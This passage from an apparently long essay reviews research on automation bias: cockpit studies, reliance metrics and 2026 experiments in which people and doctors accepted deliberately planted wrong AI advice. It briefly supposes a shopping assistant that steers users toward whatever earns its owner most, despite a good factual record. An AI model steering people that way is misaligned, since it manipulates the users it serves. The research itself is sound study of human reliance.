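The fifth premise is that obeying a harmful order and accepting wrong AI advice come from the same tendency. You On AI Field Guide's *Automation Bias*, an undated web page for general readers, claims that people who follow a faulty machine reproduce the "central dynamic" of Milgram's experiments because they put an outside authority's judgment in place of their own. Both are deference, but they look quite different to the person deferring.

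| | Obeying a harmful order | Accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conflict | Often strong | Usually none |
| Felt pressure | An authority insists | Little, apart from lack of time |
| Awareness of error | The person knows or suspects that the act is wrong | The person thinks the answer is right |
| Who suffers | Someone else | Often the user, sometimes a client or patient |
| What would make the person stop | An easy way out, or allies who refuse | A reason to doubt the answer, and time to check it |

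The difference in who is harmed is the least consistent, since a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis harms a patient. The other differences mostly depend on whether the person knows the answer is wrong, since someone who doesn't know needs no pressure to accept it and won't look for a way to avoid doing so.

Overreliance and obedience can also occur separately. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers didn't know the cases were fake, and nobody had ordered them to cite fake ones. In Ghent, participants followed most of the orders to give real shocks without accepting any false information about what they were doing.

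This doesn't refute the premise, because two different behaviors can still have a common cause. Early research on automation bias gives some evidence about whether these two do.

### Where the idea of automation bias came from

The idea of overreliance comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes work with Kathleen Mosier on its two forms. A person makes an omission error by missing something an automated aid fails to flag, and a commission error by following the aid's wrong instruction.

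In one experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges never did. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Yet they handled more events correctly overall, 88.67 compared with 83.68, because they gained about 11 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 where it failed.

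Skitka then asked whether people who follow a wrong instruction don't look at the gauges, or look but trust the computer more. In three paper scenarios, 200 students read the computer's recommendation next to a gauge reading that contradicted it, and learned how reliable each source was. In one scenario, the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the averages in the three scenarios were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concludes that the students in the flight simulator had not checked the gauges.

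This counts against the fifth premise. Putting the contrary evidence in plain view removed the bias when people made their choices on paper, but many of Milgram's teachers kept giving shocks even though they could hear the learner screaming through the wall. The comparison isn't decisive, since choosing on paper is much easier than flying. Later researchers also found that some people look at a contradictory reading and discount it, or look at it without taking it in.

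In the flight simulator study, however, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which sounds a little like the agentic state. But this correlation comes from 39 people who answered a questionnaire after the flights, so some may have given that answer to excuse their errors. Letting a machine monitor gauges, as it was designed to do, is also very different from disowning responsibility for a man's pain.

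A further experiment, with 144 students, tested remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions. Explaining the two kinds of error to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but didn't help them notice what the aid had missed. In Milgram's laboratory, obedience fell sharply when two colleagues refused to continue. The comparison is loose, because Milgram's colleagues were actors who refused openly and Skitka's co-pilots were students busy with multiplication problems. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and traced it largely to attention, whereas Milgram's teachers were paying attention to what they were doing.

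On this evidence, the two tendencies overlap only partly, if at all, and the fifth premise is weak. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) bases its warning about human oversight of AI on automation bias itself, without relying on that premise.

### Measuring reliance

Overreliance is a behavior, and a user may have to rely on a program they distrust. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do with advice.

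The usual measure for numerical estimates is the weight of advice, which Xu and colleagues also used for donations. It is how far someone moves toward the advice, as a share of the gap between the advice and their first estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. When a person and an adviser are equally competent, the best weight is 0.5, which averages their two estimates, according to *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015). The best weight is higher if the adviser is more competent. Group averages can mislead because people often either ignore advice or copy it, so an average of 0.5 may mean that half the group ignored the advice and half copied it.

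For questions with a right answer, researchers compare the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer. The overreliance rate is the share of cases in which the person switched, among those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. The underreliance rate is the share in which the person kept their first answer, among cases where it was wrong and the advice was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if the person and the AI agree from the start, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI.

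Studies differ in what they count as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers. Ten counted any final acceptance of wrong advice, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Another ten counted only cases where the person and the AI had initially disagreed. Rates from the two groups aren't comparable, because the broader definition includes errors the AI didn't cause.

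Most of these researchers asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice. In everyday use, people often see the AI's answer before forming their own. Committing to an answer first might make participants more stubborn, although Introzzi, in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, found comparable reliance with and without this step.

A person who accepts right advice more often than wrong advice can discriminate between them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured this in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. The difference, 14 percentage points, is the simplest measure of discrimination.

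Researchers often use d-prime instead. Imagine that every piece of advice gives the person a feeling of how trustworthy it is, and that they accept whatever feels trustworthy enough. Right advice should feel better on average than wrong advice. D-prime is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

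Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A score of zero means the person can't tell right advice from wrong, whether they accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. The averages from Berger and colleagues give a score of −0.41 − (−0.84), or about 0.43. Given one right and one wrong piece of advice, a person with that score would pick the right one about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

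These people lost far more correct answers by ignoring the AI than by believing it. In 21 percent of all cases the AI disagreed with them and was right, and in 13 percent it disagreed and was wrong. At the switching rates above, they lost about 14 correct answers in every 100 by ignoring right advice and fewer than 3 by accepting wrong advice.

### A worked example

Suppose a person working alone gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, while one AI gets 90 right and another gets 50. Assume the person's errors are independent of each AI's.

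| Out of 100 cases | With the AI that gets 90 right | With the AI that gets 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 35 |
| Only the person right | 7 | 35 |
| Only the AI right | 27 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 15 |
| Score if the person always accepts | 90 | 50 |

Someone who always accepts the better AI's answer changes 7 right answers to wrong ones and 27 wrong answers to right ones. With the AI that is wrong half the time, the same habit changes 35 right answers to wrong ones and 15 wrong answers to right ones. The overreliance rate is 100 percent with both AIs.

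High acceptance is therefore not irrational in itself. Rejecting some of the better AI's advice helps only if the person can tell which advice is wrong. Rejecting all of it would lose 27 right corrections and avoid only 7 wrong ones, so to do better than accepting everything, the person would have to reject wrong advice at almost four times the rate at which they reject right advice. The people in the ten datasets rejected 80 percent of wrong advice and 66 percent of right advice, a ratio of 1.2. Someone who rejected advice at those rates would get about 78 cases right, which is better than working alone but much worse than accepting everything.

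Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the usual definitions can contradict each other in such cases. If a person with an AI does better than they would alone but worse than the AI, they have presumably followed it too little. Yet researchers who examine the errors may find that most came from accepting wrong advice, and diagnose overreliance. Guo and colleagues instead ask how often an ideally rational person with the same information would follow the AI when the two disagree. They then separate two losses, one from accepting too much or too little advice overall and one from accepting the wrong pieces of it.

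The example also shows a limit on what we can learn about harm from experiments. Researchers who study wrong advice need plenty of it, so they may plant many more errors than a good system makes. Suppose participants accept 80 percent of the wrong advice from an AI that is wrong half the time. They lose 28 of the 35 cases that they had right and the AI had wrong. With the better AI, they would lose fewer than 6 cases at the same rate, and they would gain more than 20 if they also accepted 80 percent of its right advice.

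The rate of overreliance measured in the laboratory may not carry over to everyday use either. People might check a reliable system less, which would make the everyday rate higher. On the other hand, participants who are used to a good AI have little reason to expect one that is wrong half the time unless the researchers warn them, so a habit of deference that serves them well in everyday use can look foolish in an experiment.

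### When deferring is reasonable

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) takes a similar argument for deferring to reliable sources from the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If a source has a record of being right more often than you are, you will be right most often if you adopt its answer outright. Weighing your own reasons against its answer lowers your accuracy toward what you could achieve alone, as in the example, where being selective meant 78 right answers instead of 90.

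This argument is about what to believe. It gave Milgram's teachers some reason to accept a scientist's word about tissue damage, but no reason to ignore a man demanding to be let out, because knowing about tissue damage doesn't entitle anyone to hold him there.

Lange accepts that users should give a proven system's answers a lot of weight, but doesn't think the answers should replace users' own reasons. An answer may not account for something the user knows, and a user who gives up their own reasons for an unexplained answer has nothing left to check it against. Lange proposes deferring by default, except when the question falls outside the system's validated domain, when there are signs of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when the user knows something the answer probably doesn't account for. In Lange's view, few current systems would qualify even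 for this default deference.

These exceptions are sensible, but they help only if users can recognize them. A doctor who knows about an allergy that isn't in the patient's file has a good reason to overrule the AI. A vague feeling that the answer is wrong is much less useful. If that feeling is no more reliable than the judgment of the people in the ten datasets, users who act on it will lose more right answers than they gain.

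A second opinion from another AI also helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models on 568 forecasting questions and finds that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by about 32 percent if their errors correlate at 0.2, but by only about 8 percent at 0.77. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that, in a small exploratory test, models from different companies were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. The models in these studies are no longer the newest, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models had more errors in common, so better models alone may not solve this.

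Shared errors matter even more for a whole profession. A hundred doctors working alone make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch some of them. Each doctor might be right to defer to an AI about a drug, but if all hundred accept the same AI's answer and it is wrong, they will all make the same mistake and none of them will disagree.

The track-record argument also gives all mistakes equal weight. In the worked example, the better AI prevents 27 errors and causes 7, so always accepting its advice does net harm if the errors it causes are, on average, about four times as harmful as those it prevents. A good record is also weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen, since even 300 cases without a serious failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1 percent.

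A record can also mislead if someone stands to gain from particular answers. The companies that build AI systems are subject to the social and economic pressures that can bias human experts, although Lange suggests that the systems themselves are not. A shopping assistant could answer a thousand factual questions correctly and still steer people to whichever product earns its owner the most, and its record on facts would make the steering more effective.

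Finally, people who always defer may lose the ability to notice when they shouldn't. Ibrahim and colleagues think it matters little if calculators make us slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are very reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about language models, which people use for writing, reasoning and general judgment, and whose errors become harder to spot as the models improve. Suppose that after a year of accepting every answer, the person in the example slipped from 70 right answers to 60 when working alone. Their score with the AI would stay at 90, so nobody would notice the decline until the AI failed.

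People can stay in practice by deciding before they see any advice. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately, and that a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4 percentage points overall, though it required the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. If each person gets 70 of 100 cases right and the AI gets 90, this method would get about 87 right. That is three more errors per 100 cases than always accepting the AI's answer, and it takes the second person's time, but people would still be able to do the work themselves.

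## Experiments on accepting wrong answers from AI

Four research teams published experiments in 2026 in which they deliberately gave students or members of the public wrong AI advice. Nobody ordered the participants to do anything, so these studies measure overreliance directly and don't depend on any theory of obedience.

### Seven puzzles and an optional chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the right answer is five cents.

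Participants had to solve seven such puzzles. Some participants had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, built into the page, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Participants always typed the final answer themselves.

The first study tested 359 people in a laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. The other 238 got 71.0 percent right when the chatbot was set to give correct answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. Compared with having no chatbot, that is a gain of 25 points and a loss of about 14, though Shaw and Nave's summary gives the loss as 15.

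People with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. This gives a d-prime of about 0.6, slightly better than the 0.43 in Berger's ten datasets. Someone with a d-prime of about 0.6 would pick the right answer about 67 percent of the time if given one right and one wrong answer from the chatbot.

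The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. A better measure is the share of right answers that the chatbot turned wrong. Suppose that people who opened the chatbot would have got 46 percent right without it, and that it had no effect on the puzzles where they left it closed. The whole 14-point loss then comes from the 53 percent of puzzles where they consulted it. On those puzzles, right answers fell by 27 points, from about 46 in 100 to 19, so the wrong advice turned roughly six in ten right answers wrong.

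People probably consulted the chatbot more when they were stuck, or when they already trusted chatbots. The acceptance rates therefore come from people who chose to ask. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, because Shaw and Nave decided at random who had access and counted every puzzle, whether or not the person opened the chatbot.

The second and third studies changed the conditions. In the second, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, with 450, some earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Including a small extra online sample, 1,372 people took part in total. The d-prime scores in the table are calculated from the acceptance rates.

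| Study and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, laboratory | 93% | 80% | 0.62 |
| 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 0.19 |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67% | 72% | −0.14 |
| 3, no pay or feedback | 88% | 80% | 0.31 |
| 3, pay and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.22 |

In the second study, people could barely tell right advice from wrong, even with unlimited time. The negative score under time pressure is probably due to chance or to how Shaw and Nave treated people who ran out of time.

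Pay and feedback together raised the rejection of wrong answers from 20 to 42 percent, but this may be mainly because people who received them could solve more of the puzzles themselves. Everyone in the third study did one puzzle without a chatbot. People with pay and feedback got it right 64 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the rest. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 64 to 46 percent in the first group and from 42 to 31 percent in the second, a relative drop of a little under 30 percent in both.

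The chatbot's 50 percent error rate was artificial, but access to it still helped on average. In the first study, people with access got about 51 percent of answers right, five points more than people without it. If they had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90 percent of the time, they would have scored about 67 percent. On the same assumption, access would have helped on average as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36 percent of the time.

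Access to the AI also made people more confident. Participants with access rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without, and the ratings didn't fall noticeably when more of the advice was wrong. This confidence matters most when a mistake would have serious consequences, because people who feel sure have little reason to check the advice.

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean accepting AI answers with little scrutiny. Their measure is broader than this definition because it counts everyone who consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer, including people who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

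GPT-4o was no longer a leading model when the paper appeared. Its skill at puzzles hardly matters, because hidden instructions decided whether it was right. But the quality of its explanations does matter, and a newer model might defend a wrong answer more convincingly.

### Film questions and "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to say they don't know an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, because language models tend to invent answers to such questions. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of the questions wrong.

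When nothing was at stake, people without AI got 27.5 percent of the questions right, and people with it got 9.2 percent. The share of "I don't know" and blank answers fell in every experiment when people had AI. The largest drop, from 44 to 3 percent, came in the second experiment, which repeated the first with prewritten AI answers because the live system had sometimes failed to respond. The smallest drop, from 17 to 1 percent, came in an experiment where people also rated their confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

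The accuracy figures are strong evidence of overreliance. The number of right answers fell by about two-thirds, so people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. If the AI had only filled gaps in their knowledge, they would have given more wrong answers but just as many right ones.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so people couldn't choose whether to see it. Without payments, accuracy fell from 27 to 7 percent. Wrong advice therefore doesn't only harm people who like asking chatbots.

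What the fall in "I don't know" answers means is less clear. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and they had little chance to find out. In some versions they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, it earns on average:

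10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents

This is positive whenever *p* is above one half. A participant who thought the AI was right six times in ten therefore had reason to copy it rather than decline. Without payments, a wrong answer had no penalty, so participants had even less reason to decline.

Such a belief would have been reasonable for someone used to better systems. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions. All three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. If one of these models had provided the advice, access to AI might well have raised accuracy.

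Payments made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, which reminded people of the payments at every question, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Their accuracy with AI rose from 11 to 16 percent, and they declined 8 percent of the questions instead of 2. Based on these averages, a person with AI still lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while a person without it lost about 3 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payments would do less to encourage "I don't know" answers when AI was available, but none of the three experiments that tested this prediction supported it.

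### Do people follow AI more than other people?

Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia's team included a human adviser. People might accept a confident stranger's wrong answer just as readily.

The last of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human advisers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and in both cases the researchers had assigned the adviser an answer to argue for.

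Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83 percent of the time and with the human 65 percent. The last question provides the most useful comparison for overreliance. On that question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was wrong half the time. When the adviser was wrong, the AI persuaded 63 percent of participants and the human 33 percent.

When the humans had to argue for a wrong answer that they themselves had rejected earlier, they persuaded only 26 percent of their listeners. Some also refused to play their part or admitted that the other person was right. GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in the earlier experiments, backed down in about 5 percent of comparable conversations, and GPT-5 never did. The humans' doubts were a handicap in this task but may be useful in ordinary life, because they can warn the listener. A chatbot following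 instructions to persuade may show no such doubts.

This experiment compares good arguments with worse ones more than it compares AI with people. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human participants' messages and used far more mathematics. The human participants had no special knowledge, so an expert might have done as well as GPT-5.

Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor". Of those with a human advisor, 53 percent thought it was an AI, which allows a rough test of whether that belief affects persuasion. The persuasion rate was 51 percent among people who guessed AI and 47 percent among people who guessed human. With only 123 people, the true difference could be almost 20 points in either direction, but there is no sign that believing an advisor was an AI made people much easier to persuade.

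Fu and Hanaki's (2024) discussion paper from Osaka University, *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, also found that people preferred a chatbot's advice. Students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, then saw an estimate from ChatGPT, from other students or from linguistics experts. They moved their estimates further toward ChatGPT's than toward other students'. They relied on ChatGPT more than on the experts in the main experiment, but less in a later one. ChatGPT's estimates were also better than the students', so this study doesn't isolate the effect of the label either.

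Testing the effect of the label alone requires giving people the same advice and attributing it to an AI for some and a person for others. The experiments on AI supervisors come close to this. People moved less toward a donation when an AI supervisor recommended it than when a human one did, and they followed a waiting rule equally often whether ChatGPT or a stranger had chosen it. Neither result concerns factual errors. A direct test could show everyone the same wrong answer, telling half of them that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did. If each participant answered one question, detecting a difference between 80 and 70 percent acceptance would take about 290 people in each group.

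Research on older algorithms suggests that the label's effect depends on the task. In Fu and Hanaki's review of this work, the two best-known results seem to conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes (algorithm aversion). Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people often give an algorithm's judgment more weight than a human's (algorithm appreciation). Fu and Hanaki also cite evidence that aversion is stronger for questions of taste or opinion than for questions with an objective answer.

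Both reactions may have appeared in Jones's last experiment, where participants learned the right answer after each conversation. GPT-5 was very persuasive from the start, and participants initially trusted it more than human advisers, but they also lost more trust in it when it made mistakes. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90 percent of participants after four right answers, but only 55 percent after two right and two wrong. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51 percent and 45 percent.

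On moral questions, the AI's advantage seems to shrink or disappear. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that AI recommendations on moral dilemmas had relatively little influence when given without reasons, and about as much as human social pressure when given with reasons. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed how to split a possible £97 prize with a charity, and were told truthfully whether they were chatting with ChatGPT or a person. They rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing. However, the average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

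That result is easy to overinterpret. Both kinds of adviser suggested giving about £36 when they named a figure, so participants had little reason to act differently. But the result does show that ratings of trust can be a poor guide to what people do.

### What reduces overreliance

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together, according to Vicente and Matute (2026) in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Having the AI explain its reasoning had for years been a popular idea for helping people spot its mistakes. Jones's third experiment suggests one reason for the result, which is that a fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a mistake as well as help them find one. On the last question, a bare statement of the wrong answer persuaded 17 percent of participants, while a conversation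 defending it persuaded 42 percent. The participants had answered these questions correctly and with great confidence.

Researchers have since tested several simpler remedies. The measures in the table differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | Wrong answers followed | 80% | 58% |
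| Feedback, adviser wrong four times before (Jones and colleagues) | Persuaded of a wrong answer | 48% | 21% |
| Feedback, adviser right four times before (Jones and colleagues) | Persuaded of a wrong answer | 38% | 67% |
| General warning, experiment 2 (Vicente and Matute) | Errors where the AI was wrong | 30% | 17% |
| General warning, experiment 3 (Vicente and Matute) | Errors where the AI was wrong | 35% | 32% |

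Feedback is effective at keeping people from believing an adviser that is always wrong. In Jones's second experiment, people who got no feedback believed a chatbot that was always wrong about as often as one that was always right (89 and 90 percent on the last question). The third experiment, which assigned feedback at random, shows that feedback can work even when people are not paid for right answers.

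The third row of the table is more worrying, because most AI systems people use are usually right. After feedback had confirmed four of the chatbot's answers in a row, two-thirds of participants gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of and accepted the chatbot's wrong one. The 95 percent interval for the increase runs from about 10 to 48 points. Participants had reason to trust the chatbot because feedback had shown them how reliable it was in general, but its good record also made its next mistake more convincing.

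In Jones's first experiment, too, participants with feedback were no better at telling which answers were wrong. On the last question, the chatbot persuaded 82 percent when it was wrong and 76 percent when it was right. They felt least sure about that question, so they had little knowledge of their own to check the chatbot's answer against. People were harder to mislead when they were very confident and correct.

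Vicente and Matute tested warnings with an easier task. Participants imagined that they were doctors and sorted pictures of tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. A label above each picture gave the AI's answer, which was right for 50 of the 60 pictures. The ten wrong answers were all for pictures with the same mixture, 60 percent one color and 40 percent the other. Participants later sorted pictures without the AI.

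In the first experiment, which had 175 students, those who read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13 percent of the mislabeled pictures, compared with 20 percent for those who read that 80 percent were correct and 29 percent for those who read neither. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error over accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings could easily be chance. There is better evidence that giving people a number, in either wording, reduces errors.

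The next two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warning cut errors substantially in the first experiment but hardly at all in the second, a preregistered replication. Combining the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 16, so the warning probably helps a little.

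In the replication, people who never had the AI's help made errors on only 4 percent of the same pictures. With the AI's help, the error rate rose to about a third, even among people who had read the warning. More than 80 percent of both AI groups said afterwards that they had noticed mistakes, so most of them didn't need to be told that the AI could be wrong.

This result complicates Skitka's finding from paper scenarios, where people didn't favor the computer once they saw a gauge reading that contradicted it. Here the evidence was also in plain view, but the AI still misled many people. Asch's volunteers similarly gave wrong answers about lines they could see clearly, but a 60–40 mixture is close enough that people could sincerely doubt what they saw.

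After the AI was turned off, people who had read the warning made errors on 15 percent of the relevant pictures, compared with 24 percent for people who hadn't read it and 6 percent for people who had never had AI help. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from picking up the AI's bias. Their evidence is that the warned group didn't differ significantly from the people who had never had AI help, while the unwarned group did. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and that difference wasn't significant either.

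Another common suggestion is to have people answer before they see the advice. All of Jones's participants did this, and they also read that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. A wrong chatbot still persuaded many of them, so neither precaution is enough. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the precautions helped. Introzzi found that people relied on advice to a similar degree whether or not they answered first. Fu and Hanaki cite a study in which physicians did best when AI advice came after their own diagnosis, so the value of answering first may depend on how much the person knows.

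### How well the results hold up

No one appears to have independently replicated Shaw and Nave's experiments yet. Their main result recurred in all three of their own studies, and the other teams, using different tasks and models, also found that wrong AI advice misleads people, so the basic effect is unlikely to be a fluke. Shaw and Nave also registered most of their predictions in advance, so readers can see that some of them failed. Readers of Milgram had to wait decades for the archive to open before they could check his account.

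The size of the effect is much less certain because the researchers chose conditions that favored it, as Milgram did when he used pilot sessions to build a situation that would produce strong obedience. Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people find tempting, Marcoccia's team chose questions that the AI would get wrong, and Jones's first two experiments ended with the question each person felt least sure about. These are sensible ways to study overreliance, but the percentages apply only to those situations.

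Disbelief is a smaller problem here than it was for Milgram. His participants had less reason to stop if they suspected that the shocks were fake, whereas someone who suspects that a chatbot is rigged has more reason to reject its answers. Suspicion would therefore make people look less reliant on AI than they are. Indifference could make them look more reliant. A participant who doesn't care about the color of a film team's uniform may copy whatever is on the screen, and a 10-cent incentive might not change that.

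The researchers' own authority may also have influenced participants, as it may have in the robot experiments. People could reasonably assume that a university wouldn't build a broken chatbot into its survey.

Acceptance rates also vary about as widely as obedience did across the versions of Milgram's experiment. A chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89 percent of Jones's participants when they were unsure of their answer and had no feedback. It persuaded 21 percent when they had initially been confident and right and knew about its earlier mistakes.

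## AI advice in professional work and everyday use

Most participants in the experiments on wrong answers had little at stake and no special knowledge of the questions. Doctors and officials might be harder to mislead because they have training, established ways of checking their work and other people's welfare to think about. But they also work under time pressure with systems that are usually right, which might have the opposite effect.

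### Doctors who received faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wanted, diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

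Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 20. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 percent in the planted-error group, an adjusted difference of 18 points.

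These averages include the three cases where both groups got sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, the first-choice diagnosis was right in about 54 to 62 percent of those, depending on whether one uses the adjusted difference. That would be a drop of roughly 29 to 37 points, not much smaller than the 40-point gap between right and wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

The course clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from faulty advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because all of them took it. No group worked without ChatGPT, so we don't know whether the doctors who got faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone.

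An older experiment suggests that experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

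| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would hardly notice that some of its radiologists were much better than others. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group was right more than twice as often as the beginners, though still less than half the time. Here too, nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so part of each group's drop in accuracy may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion.

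The doctors who gain most from good advice may also be the most easily misled by bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a study of rare blood disorders, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement. One would expect this if the less experienced doctors couldn't easily judge the suggestions, like the nurses in Hofling's study who had never heard of the drug.

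Doctors can also underuse AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Expertise apparently doesn't guarantee that people will recognize good advice either.

Most of this evidence comes from written cases or stored images. One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real consultations, where some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers tested whether they could use a classifier to identify those doctors from their notes, and it did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that doctors didn't directly adopt the chatbot's text.

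It is good evidence against wholesale copying but much weaker evidence about overreliance. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusion as a competent doctor, the notes would look alike even if some doctors accepted everything it wrote. The difference would appear only in cases where the chatbot was wrong, and those could easily go unnoticed in an average over all the notes.

### Going back to working without AI

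During a colonoscopy, an AI system can mark possible growths on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish clinics introduced such a system. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 points).

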